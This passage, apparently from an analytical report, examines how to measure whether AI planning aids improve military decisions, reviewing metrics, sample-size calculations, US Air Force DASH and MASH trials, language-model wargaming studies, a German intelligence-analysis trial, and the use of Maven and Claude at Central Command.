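To measure quality above that bar, researchers can run each plan against several opponents in several simulations. Suppose one plan scores 75 against a script, 70 against a trained agent and 20 against an agent trained specifically to beat it, while another plan scores 55, 52 and 49. The first has the higher average, 55 compared with 52, but many commanders would prefer the second. Reporting both the average and the worst result lets them see this trade-off. The agent that helped write the plan should not be one of the opponents, because it would probably respond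 the way it predicted when it gave the advice.

Aids are also supposed to reveal options that people overlook. Before the trial, experts can list the distinct options in each scenario, and researchers can then count how many each team considered. The experts will overlook some too, but researchers can estimate how many by using two independent panels. If one panel lists 12 options and the other lists 10, with 8 in common, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The panels found 14 between them, so about one is missing. That estimate is probably too low if the panels' members went to the same staff colleges, because they would tend to overlook the same options.

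A commander also needs to know how far to trust a plan. Each team can state the probability that its plan will succeed against a set of opponents, and researchers can then compute the *Brier score*, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. A lower score is better. A team that always says 90 per cent but succeeds 60 per cent of the time scores 0.33, and one that says 60 per cent with the same record scores 0.24. The second team is *calibrated* because its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds. An aid that improves plans slightly but makes every team certain of success could do more harm than good.

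The time measured should cover the whole job, from the commander's guidance to the finished plan, including data entry, checking and corrections. Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that combines people's ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. A lower score isn't always better, because effort may fall when the aid does the arithmetic or when the officers stop checking the aid's work.

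To help distinguish these explanations, researchers can plant errors in some of the AI's advice, such as sending a convoy over a bridge that the intelligence summary lists as destroyed, and count how often the team notices. They must also count how often the team rejects sound advice, since a team that rejects everything would catch every error. The errors should be rare, because people who find one in every plan will check far more carefully than they would at work. Researchers should measure the aid's overall benefit only in rounds without planted errors, because the errors make the aid look worse than it is.

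### Speed, number of options and trust

Organisations often report easier measures instead. For example, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the US Air Force's DASH 2 trial. Software in the trial took seconds to produce 30 times as many options as human-only teams, but its accuracy was about the same as theirs.

Speed matters when the situation changes while the staff is planning. The best way to account for it is to set a realistic deadline and grade whatever each team has by then. A faster aid will raise the grade if the team uses the time saved to improve the plan. Without a deadline, a faster time shows only that the staff decided sooner, and the decision may be bad.

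Extra options help only if someone can pick out the good ones. Suppose all the options are equally good, but the software's ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. With three options, the top-rated one will look about 8 points better than it is. With 100, it will look about 25 points better, because the top-rated option is the one with the largest error in its favour. A staff that can check only five plans properly may therefore gain very little from the other 95.

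Trust is an even weaker measure of decision quality. In the cadet experiment, describing an AI as extensively tested made people follow it more, although its advice was no better. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people's trust in an AI teammate tended to decline because they had overestimated the AI at first. A high trust rating on the first day may reflect that overestimate. Researchers should still ask about trust, since it can explain why officers ignored good advice, but the goal is trust that rises and falls with the aid's accuracy.

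### How many plans a trial needs

Small trials can easily miss a large benefit. When *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the viability rates without and with the aid, the number of independent plans needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 gives the test at most a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a rise from 48 to 68 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4672 / 0.04, or about 92 plans per group.

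Plans from the same team are not independent, because a good team tends to write several good ones. If each team writes *m* plans and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number grows by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five plans per team and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so each group needs about 202 plans, which requires 41 teams with the aid and 41 without. Asking each team for ten plans instead of five only reduces the number to 34 teams per group, because a team's extra plans mostly provide information about how good that team is.

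Detecting smaller benefits takes far more teams. Detecting a rise of 10 points, from 48 to 58 per cent, takes about 850 plans per group, or 170 teams. Detecting the 2-point difference between the stronger and weaker agents in the table would take about 19,000 plans per group. With 202 plans, the margin of error on that comparison would be about 14 points either way. The trial could therefore rule out a very large advantage from superhuman play but could not detect a small one.

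The study needs the fewest teams when every team works in both conditions. If the correlation of 0.3 comes entirely from lasting differences in skill, which affect both conditions equally, about 13 teams that each write five plans with the aid and five without would be enough in theory. A careful researcher would recruit more, because the formula is unreliable for so few teams and the aid may help some of them much more than others. The number of scenarios also matters, because a thousand plans for the same two river crossings would accurately measure the aid's effect on those crossings but provide very little evidence about the rest of a campaign.

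Some researchers doubt that small studies should aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that a research team tried its protocol on volunteers and concluded that it was better to describe in detail how AI changed people's work. The paper argues that nobody currently uses such studies to make a simple yes-or-no decision. Aiming for detailed description is good advice for a first trial with six teams, which can reveal that officers misread the map display or never open the second option. But an armed force deciding whether to buy the aid for every brigade does face a yes-or-no decision, and it needs an estimate of the benefit with a margin of error.

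### Judging decisions without a true answer

An exam question has an answer key, but the plan for capturing a town has none. Expert panels are the usual substitute. At least two experts should grade each plan separately, so that researchers can measure how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. The common measure for two graders is *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

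Suppose two graders each call 60 of 100 plans viable and give the same label to 80 of them. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time, so κ is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. That is moderate agreement. The raw figure of 80 per cent looks better because it includes agreement expected by chance.

Careless grading makes real benefits look smaller. If graders mislabel one in ten good plans and one in ten bad plans, a true rise of 20 percentage points will look like 16, and the trial will need 147 independent plans per group instead of 92. Experts can also agree closely and still be wrong, so researchers should run the rejected plans in a simulation too.

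A simulation also makes it possible to calculate *regret*, the difference between the best available result and the one the team achieved:

regret(x) = highest u(x′) over all known plans x′ − u(x)

If the best plan anyone has found averages 70 points and the team's plan averages 62, the regret is 8 points. Every error in the simulation carries over into this figure, which will rise if someone later finds a better plan.

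The comparison must also use only what the team could have known. In the example of the enemy position, waiting was the right decision when the probability that the position was weak was 40 per cent. A grader who judged by the outcome would mark that decision as a mistake in 40 per cent of such cases. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) avoids this by calculating how much each piece of information would improve the expected result of an ideal decision-maker. If the AI's forecast would still help an ideal decision-maker who already knew what the team had decided, the team did not make full use of the forecast.

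This benchmark works only if the scenario contains enough information for an ideal decision-maker to solve it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, reviewed 39 studies that claimed to find bias in people's use of AI advice. Only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one version of the experiment. A planning trial should therefore tell officers how the commander weighs casualties against delay and how reliable the AI has been. Otherwise, a team that rejects the AI's advice may simply have made different assumptions.

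It is hard to judge a decision aid by later outcomes because the decision often determines which outcomes anyone sees. A headquarters that cancels a raid never learns whether the raid would have succeeded. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found a way around part of it in a trial at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin.

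An algorithm there predicts whether people awaiting trial will miss court or commit new crimes, and recommends either cash bail or release on a signature. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. A judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then misbehaves, or demanding cash from someone who would have behaved if released. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But it equals the number of people who would have behaved if released, minus those who were in fact released and behaved. Because of the random assignment, the first of these numbers is a similar share of cases with and without the recommendation, so it cancels out when the researchers compare the two groups:

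change in mistakes = change in (released and misbehaved) − change in (released and behaved)

The trial can therefore show whether the recommendation reduced mistakes, even though the total number of mistakes remains unknown. In 1,891 cases, the judge agreed with the algorithm 70 per cent of the time without seeing its recommendation and 75.5 per cent of the time with it. The share of wrong decisions did not change, so a study that measured only agreement would have made the algorithm look modestly useful. Because the algorithm had produced a recommendation for every case, the researchers could also put bounds on how well it would have done alone. It made more mistakes than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who would have behaved without it.

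Armed forces could use this method for decisions they make often, such as which convoys to escort, but not for a decision that comes once in a war. The method assumes that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision. In the court, this meant that the person awaiting trial did not know whether the judge had seen a recommendation. An enemy who discovers which headquarters relies on an AI may change tactics, which would make the comparison invalid.

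### Official test guidance

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) already sets rules for much of this. It covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in which testers judge whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate the AI together with the people and equipment around it. The measures include accuracy, response time, how often the system does things it should not, how well users can predict and interpret its actions, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. Planting errors would be a good way to test the last of these.

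The manual also requires a test set that the developers never see. This set must include unfamiliar examples and allow for faulty inputs, and it should grow over time. Testers must report how similar the test data are to the training data and to real operations. These rules address the problem of familiar scenarios well, but the manual covers comparison groups less fully. It calls for an evaluation of human-machine teaming, but its main list of measures does not include having staffs with and without the aid plan the same operation.

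A larger gap is that the December 2024 edition of the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, because test methods for that are the most mature. It therefore excludes both kinds of system that armed forces now hope will advise their planners: agents trained by self-play, which use reinforcement learning, and language models, which are generative AI. The department said it would extend the manual when suitable methods had matured.

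Guidance for earlier stages of development is broader. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) tells programmes to test human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust" while they are still designing the system and deciding how to use it, because later changes are expensive. The department's companion *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that remove or greatly reduce the role of human operators, so it is less relevant to systems that advise people.

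The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) also has a framework for *human-systems integration*, the work of fitting equipment to the people who use it. This is separate from its framework for testing how AI fits into a larger technical system. An aid can pass the technical tests, with every message arriving in the right format, and still leave its users worse off. The office also asks programmes whether they have clear indicators for retiring a capability. For a decision aid, that could mean agreeing before the trial to end the project if viability rises by less than 5 points compared with a checklist.

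As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its test policies for weapon systems by the end of the year, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. The recommendation behind the revision concerns repeated testing with digital models of the equipment, and would not by itself add comparisons between staffs with and without a decision aid.

### Benchmarks for people and AI together

A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks on which developers compare systems, and almost all benchmarks test the AI alone. Chess research also mostly studies the AI alone, despite the long history of human-engine teams. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 groups of recent studies. Of these, 63 examined the choice of moves, and only 7 measured whether people and AI did well together, none of them with a language model.

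In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested whether an AI's score when working alone can replace a score measured with users. They collected answers to 396 questions from a standard multiple-choice test from people alone, from two language models alone, and from people who discussed the questions with a model in more than 7,000 conversations. The models' accuracy when working alone did not predict the accuracy of their users. A buyer who chose between two aids by their benchmark scores could therefore choose the less helpful one.

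Several researchers have proposed changing the benchmarks to test people and AI as a team. *UpBench* (2025) describes a proposal by Haupt and Brynjolfsson for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that tests of AI against people push developers towards replacing workers, and that tests of teams would reward skills such as asking good questions and admitting uncertainty. They propose measuring the team's results, the effects on its human members, and how smoothly people and AI work together. For a military planner, the team's results matter most, because a team can work together smoothly and still produce a bad plan.

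The obvious objection to testing with people is that recruiting them takes months, while a developer can run a conventional benchmark overnight. Kulveit and colleagues suggest three levels of testing: quick tests of the AI alone for basic screening, simulated users while developers refine the design, and real participants when the system is close to deployment. Chang and colleagues provide some support for the middle level. After they trained a simulated user on part of their data, the correlation between its results and those of real people on new questions rose by more than 20 points. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulated users probably show too little bias, fatigue and variety, whereas the staff of a headquarters will show plenty of all three by the third night of an operation. Their other suggestions, shared test platforms and crowdsourced participants, work better for everyday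 tasks than for planning, because few members of the public can judge a plan for a river crossing.

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for people and AI programming together. Forty-five experienced users worked on tasks with and without an AI coding agent. The AI alone solved 0.67 per cent of tasks, people alone 18.89 per cent, and people with the AI 31.11 per cent, a synergy of about 12 points over people alone. But the researchers chose the tasks to produce this synergy. They accepted a task template only if a standard model solved no more than 5 per cent of its trial versions and each of several leading models solved no more than 10 per cent. They also added tedious work that made the tasks inefficient for people to finish alone.

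Such tasks are useful for comparing aids, because a difference in the pairs' scores is unlikely to come from the AI solving the problem alone. They can't show how much an aid would help in an ordinary week, when some problems are easy for the AI and others are easy for people. Models also improve, so a task that needed both partners in 2025 may soon need only one. Anyone running a military version would have to replace the scenarios regularly and estimate how often a real headquarters meets each kind.

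The Pentagon has begun to ask for something similar. In March 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence invited companies to build a common test system for AI under the MYSTIC DEPOT programme. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, reports that the tests must show whether teams of people and AI achieve better results than "either humans or AI alone". This is the definition of synergy, and most published trials have not met that standard. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) adds that the system should let experts compare workload, usability and mission performance for people, AI and the two together, and should simulate damaged networks and hostile inputs.

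The Federation of American Scientists memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* also urges the Pentagon to develop measures for human-AI teams, run its own tests instead of relying on vendors, and keep testing after it buys a system. Independent testing is especially important for a joint benchmark because a vendor can coach any participants it supplies, as well as tune the agent to any scenarios it knows. The MYSTIC DEPOT request calls for "gaming resistance", which for a planning aid would mean secret scenarios, officers the vendor has never met, and a comparison group that gets the same amount of training on a simpler tool.

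## Planning trials with military operators

The best-known trials of AI planning aids with serving personnel are a US Air Force series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. For about two weeks, programmers from several companies and one military team write software in Las Vegas alongside the battle managers who will try it. Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, so they plan single missions under time pressure, not campaigns. The trials test whether planning software helps the people who would use it, but they can't show whether superhuman play helps, because there is no official account of any of the tools being good at a game.

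Each of the three trials in 2025 dealt with a different task. If a crew detected an enemy radar, for example, the software in DASH 1 suggested responses under the rules of engagement, such as jamming or bombing it. In DASH 2, the software chose the aircraft and weapon. In DASH 3, it added whatever else the mission needed, such as tankers, jammers and a route, to make a complete course of action.

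### Fast answers and the time to check them

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account of DASH 1, held in April 2025. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. With the software, they made decisions seven times faster on average. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the programme, said the software, coded in only a week, made about as many errors as people did.

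The crews worked without the software first, so some of the gain could come from practice, though practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster. Accounts differ on whether the software or the crews handled the extra problems. Cannon said that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone, and produced three times as many valid solutions. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reported that the software doubled the number of problems that people could address. Only the second account describes augmentation, because in the first the software may have answered problems that no officer had time to look at, while the crew dealt with no more than before.

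In DASH 2, held in July 2025, the software was much faster than people and about as accurate. According to Henley, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review those for a single problem. In one case, the recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 per cent. Such a quick fix is encouraging, but the programmers could make it only after someone had checked the recommendations.

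Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the trials, was more cautious than the official release. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him as saying that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave an example of the subtle errors it made: choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. An officer who hadn't checked the forecast could easily approve that plan, because the aircraft, weapon and target would all look right. Claude's remarks are compatible with the official finding on accuracy, since human crews also make mistakes.

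Claude said the tools took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense calculated that the software was about 400 times as fast. Checking the plans removes most of that advantage. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check each plan (an invented figure) and 70 per cent of the plans are viable. Finding the first viable one takes 1/0.7 checks on average, or just under three minutes. The human crews spent a little over five minutes on each plan, so the software would roughly halve the time. The advantage is larger if someone also has to check the crews' plans, but still far below 400 times.

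### What DASH 3 compared

DASH 3, in September 2025, produced the most impressive figures for quality. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of those people produced. Software in the trial could produce a course of action in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes.

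The software scored 97 per cent and people without it scored 48 per cent, but Henley gives no viability figure for crews that used the tools, so the published results do not show augmentation. The reliance formula gives an idea of how much the missing figure could vary. Suppose the adviser is right 97 per cent of the time, and crews are right 48 per cent of the time on their own and accept 60 per cent of its bad plans. If they accept 80 per cent of its good plans, they will be right about 87 per cent of the time. If they accept only half, that falls to about 72 per cent. Either would be a large improvement, but an air force choosing a tool to buy needs to know which figure is closer to the truth.

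The participants used the software, and one of them, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of its outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. If crews had to finish these plans themselves, the time they spent should be added to the software's time before it is compared with 19 minutes.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the trial, gave further reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Most of the American, Canadian and British participants had trained for air operations, but the trial's problems included protecting a drifting Navy ship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One enlisted participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The participants also used unclassified substitutes for their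 normal networks and data, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. The 48 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how often experienced crews fail at their usual work. It is a more reasonable baseline for unfamiliar emergencies, when crews most need help.

The software worked from better-organised data than the people did. Both received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of missiles and jammers and their chances of success. The people often forgot or misremembered details. The company behind the best tool had reorganised the spreadsheets, put the data into a consistent form and translated the written passages so that its software could use them. A better comparison would give one group of crews the same reorganised tables and a search box. If that group reached 70 per cent, the tables and search box would explain 22 points of the 49-point gap, and the Air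 Force could get almost half the benefit without an AI planner.

Preparation also takes time, which the trial's figure of under a minute does not appear to include. This is a minor problem if a company can prepare a missile table once and use it for months, but a more serious one if the table changes during the battle.

Ohlund's team saw no *hallucinations*, the term for false information that a language model invents. Restricting the software to checked data is known to reduce them. But a plan can fail without any invented facts, as the infrared example from DASH 2 shows. The simulation in DASH 3 could not fully include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Planning around a closed airfield is a different skill from noticing that cloud will block a sensor's view. If the scenarios contained no such cloud, they did not test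 whether the tools would repeat the DASH 2 mistake.

Generating courses of action is also just one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model of battle management. If every step took equally long, doing this one instantly would shorten the whole process by less than 8 per cent. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that the tools would eventually become parts of a larger command system.

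### Choosing the best of six

The Air Force published the score of the best-scoring tool. The top scorer among several tools is usually not as good as its score suggests. Suppose six tools each produce viable plans 80 per cent of the time, and judges mark 30 plans from each. The highest of the six scores will usually be above 80 per cent, even though the tools are equally good.

Let F(k) be the probability that one tool gets at most *k* plans right. If the tools' results are independent, then

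probability that the best tool gets at most *k* right = F(k)⁶

By this formula, the winning tool gets 26.6 plans right on average, or about 89 per cent. The organisers would overstate its quality by 9 points even if they marked every plan correctly. The table repeats the calculation for better tools. Its last column gives the chance that the winning tool gets at least 29 of the 30 plans right, the closest equivalent to the 97 per cent in DASH 3.

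| True viability of all six tools | Average score of the best tool | Chance that the best tool scores 97% or more |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 89% | 6% |
| 85% | 93% | 26% |
| 90% | 96% | 70% |

A winning score of 97 per cent would therefore be quite ordinary among six tools with a true viability rate of 90 per cent. But selection can't explain the whole gap between software and people. If all six had a true rate of only 48 per cent, the best would average about 60 per cent and almost never reach 97. Under the conditions of the trial, the best DASH 3 tool was almost certainly better at this task than the people were.

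The size of the overstatement depends on how many plans the judges marked, which neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports. With 300 plans from each tool instead of 30, the top score among six tools with a true rate of 80 per cent would average about 83 per cent. Real tools also differ in quality, so much of the winner's lead may be genuine. The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new scenarios. In the illustration, its average would fall back to 80 per cent.

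Publishing the other tools' scores would also help. Breaking Defense reports only that at least one of them made fewer errors than people. An air force can buy the best tool, but if the others scored 50 per cent, the result depends heavily on one company's preparation. If they all scored above 90 per cent, the method probably works.

### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in a larger trial called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that each simulation linked three tools from different teams. For example, one tool would propose jamming the enemy radar, the next would rank the available jammers, and the last would add the supporting aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory built the software that passed data between them.

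Linking the tools saves crews from retyping one tool's answer into another, but it also passes errors from one tool to the next. If each tool is right 90 per cent of the time when its input is correct, all three are right only about 73 per cent of the time. A crew can prevent some failures by checking the first answer before the second tool uses it, though checking slows the work. The tools also rank several options, so a good plan may still be ranked second when the first choice is wrong.

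Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, says in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) that a week earlier the crew had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. With the tool, it could complete five or six in that time. Unlike DASH 3, this trial produced a result for people using the software. But the result is one captain's estimate of speed, and the crew had gained a week's practice in the meantime.

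The crew also helped to shape the tool, as programmers sat behind the operators and changed the software in response to their comments. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part in the trial, credited this collaboration with a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of plans during the second week. This is a good way to build software, but it makes the results harder to apply elsewhere. A crew at another base would receive the finished tool without having influenced its design or having programmers there to change it.

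A further two-week trial in July 2026 had a better basis for comparison. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes runs with and without the companies' tools. Software displayed measurements from each run, so the companies could see at once whether their tools had helped. Because they could also adjust the tools to do well on those measurements, the final runs should include other measurements that the companies have not seen.

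The problems were also harder, with scenarios designed by veteran operators and rules of engagement that could change while a crew was planning. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, who commands the host squadron, said this "isn't a scenario from a video game". Ohlund said the trial focused on game theory and gave crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. It was therefore closer than earlier trials to the problems that researchers train game-playing agents to solve, where the best move depends on what an opponent does. Viability is a poor measure for such problems, because a plan that can be carried out may still be the one the enemy wants.

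The Air Force has collected more data than it has published. Its 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people work with equipment, recorded performance, workload and teaming in DASH 2, but Henley gives no workload scores. After the July 2026 trial, Frost said the data and observations showed that a well-designed team of people and machines could free up an operator's "cognitive resources". Henley gives no figures for that either. Without such figures, nobody outside the programme can tell whether the tools made the work easier or crews just spent the effort they saved on planning on checking instead.

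The evidence on decision quality has the same gap. After MASH, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions. The official accounts of the two 2026 trials give no viability rates. But the Air Force ran crews both with and without tools in DASH 1, DASH 2 and the July trial, so it probably already has the data to calculate augmentation. Publishing those results, with the number of plans and each tool's score, would be more informative than running another sprint.

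### A language model in StarCraft II

Researchers can also test a planner without a crew by running its plans in a game. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a US Army Research Laboratory study, tested plans from GPT-4 Turbo in a military version of StarCraft II. Newer language models have long since surpassed GPT-4 Turbo. In the game's TigerClaw scenario, Blue's 16 units must cross a river with four bridges from west to east, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective on the far side.

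The model receives the mission, a description of the terrain, short extracts from army doctrine, and the position of every unit on both sides. It returns a plan with a name, a short explanation and one order for each unit, such as attacking towards a point or engaging a particular enemy. A commander can read the plan and ask for changes in ordinary language. This avoids much of the work of turning a trained agent's moves into advice. Once the battle starts, each unit follows its order until the end, and the score is

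score = 10 × (bridge crossings + enemy units destroyed − retreats over a bridge − own units lost)

The model's plans scored higher on average than reinforcement-learning agents that earlier researchers had trained for this scenario. The best of those agents had trained on 112,000 simulated battles, while the language model had no training on the game and produced a plan within seconds. After two rounds of written feedback, the model's scores rose and became more consistent. The best version averaged 3.4 per cent less than a human expert. The expert had the advantage of being able to redirect units throughout the battle, while the model gave each unit a single order at the start.

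However, the model's plans lost more of Blue's units than the other methods did, and the expert lost the fewest. The score only partly reflects this difference. A unit that crosses a bridge, destroys one enemy and then dies still adds 10 points, so losing it this way scores higher than leaving it on the west bank. A commander would care more about those losses than about a 3.4 per cent difference in score. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the losses came from giving only one order per unit, which is plausible because a unit under heavy fire could not withdraw.

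The opponent was also easy to plan against. The game's standard AI moved enemy units to fixed positions at the crossings and had them fire at anything in range, while one air unit flew a set patrol. Because the model knew where every enemy unit was and the enemy never changed its plan, the test could not show how the model handles deception or a counter-attack. Goecks and Waytowich hope to use an enemy that reacts.

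To keep the comparison consistent, the researchers gave the same two instructions as feedback on every plan, instead of having a commander discuss each plan with the model. The first was to send both of the model's air units against the enemy's air unit. The second was to guard one bridge with only the scout and send the rest of the ground force in two groups against the enemy's artillery. These instructions contain much of a good plan. The improvement shows that the model could follow them, but an officer who did not already know how to win might give worse ones.

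Each version's results come from 50 simulated battles, ten runs of each of five plans. The game is mostly deterministic, so these amount to little more than five independent tests.

Human benchmarks can vary as well. Goecks and Waytowich cite an earlier study in which trained agents matched or surpassed human experts at this scenario, but in their own comparison the expert beat those agents. Even in studies of the same game, the meaning of "better than an expert" can therefore depend on who the expert was and how well that person knew the controls.

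### Writing and running wargames

Language models may be more useful for preparing wargames than for playing them. In *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026), Meerveld et al. had wargaming experts compare texts by people and by language models for tasks at several stages of a wargame, from its design onwards. The experts judged the model's text to be at least as good as the human text on every task where a comparison was possible. Experts who can run wargames are scarce, so a model that drafts usable material could let armed forces run more wargames.

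This claim is more modest than a claim to beat expert players, and the evidence fits it better because the experts judged the product that a game's organisers would use. The study's further expectation, that more wargames will lead to better decisions, needs a separate test, because a well-written scenario can still leave out the dilemma that players most need to face. Researchers could run the same game with each set of texts, without telling players which they had, and compare what the players learned.

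Running a game requires more precision than describing one. In November 2025, the NATO Joint Warfare Centre tested language models in *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*, a wargame designed for the purpose. When the AI played the whole game alone, it produced a coherent story but made "critical procedural failures". In the next phase, it worked with people and explained the rules well, but often failed to apply them accurately. The organisers then rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the AI followed them considerably better.

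The centre gives no scores, so it is unclear how many errors remained. The case still resembles DASH 3, where the best tool also depended on people who had reorganised its input. Reorganising input is worthwhile for a wargame that an organisation will play many times, but harder to justify in a crisis in which the documents change every hour.

*Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge*, from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes a demonstration with the company Frazer-Nash of how models could summarise the huge amount of data that a wargame generates, once the game is over. A summary is easier to check than a plan because an analyst can compare it with the record of the game, although few will do so for every sentence.

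### A randomised trial in Germany

The clearest test of whether AI helps military staff comes from intelligence analysis, which supplies the facts that planners use. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 people from a master's programme in intelligence and security to work with or without an AI tool. One of the four researchers worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

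Participants had to brief a commander on the 2017 poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria, which governments gave conflicting accounts of. They all had half an hour and the same 50 news articles. About a third of the articles were directly useful, another third mentioned the attack only in passing, and the rest were irrelevant but contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". The AI group could ask questions in ordinary language, read automatic summaries, and see names and places highlighted. The control group used the same interface, but with a keyword search and the first words of each paragraph.

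Participants first answered factual questions and cited a source for each answer. They then used NATO's five-point scale to rate how likely various statements were. The AI group gave better answers, and its probability ratings were closer to those of experts. The group did not report more confidence in its sources, which is a good sign because an aid that makes people more certain can lead them to check less.

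This design avoids most of the problems in the DASH results. It measured the work of people using the aid rather than the aid's output alone. The control group had a working search function, so the comparison shows what the AI features added to an ordinary database.

The trial had only 30 participants, though. If they were evenly divided, a difference had to be at least about one standard deviation for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Differences found in small trials tend to be overestimates, so a larger trial would probably show a smaller benefit. Nitzl and colleagues also warn that AI has limits when information is ambiguous or contradictory, which is when a commander most needs an analyst.

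The choice of event may also have helped the AI, because the language model's training data probably included accounts of the attack. The researchers noticed in other tests that summaries could include too much of this outside knowledge. Requiring a source for every factual answer limited the problem in the first part of the task, but the probability ratings had no such safeguard. A repeat of the trial should use an invented event or one that happened after the model's training ended.

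## Evidence from use in real operations

The United States used AI decision aids on a large scale in Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Commanders say AI helped them do it, but nobody ran part of the campaign without AI for comparison.

### Maven and Claude at Central Command

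The main system was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in drone and satellite images. The software shows these on one map with other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces. When an officer selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The officer can then order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen.

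At Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, Maven also included Anthropic's language model Claude. Accounts of Claude's role differ. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Claude did not recommend targets directly, but linked Maven's other parts and made them easier to use. A source in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* said that Claude's main task was to sift and summarise intelligence reports. If that is right, praise for Claude is evidence about its summaries, not about the choice of targets.

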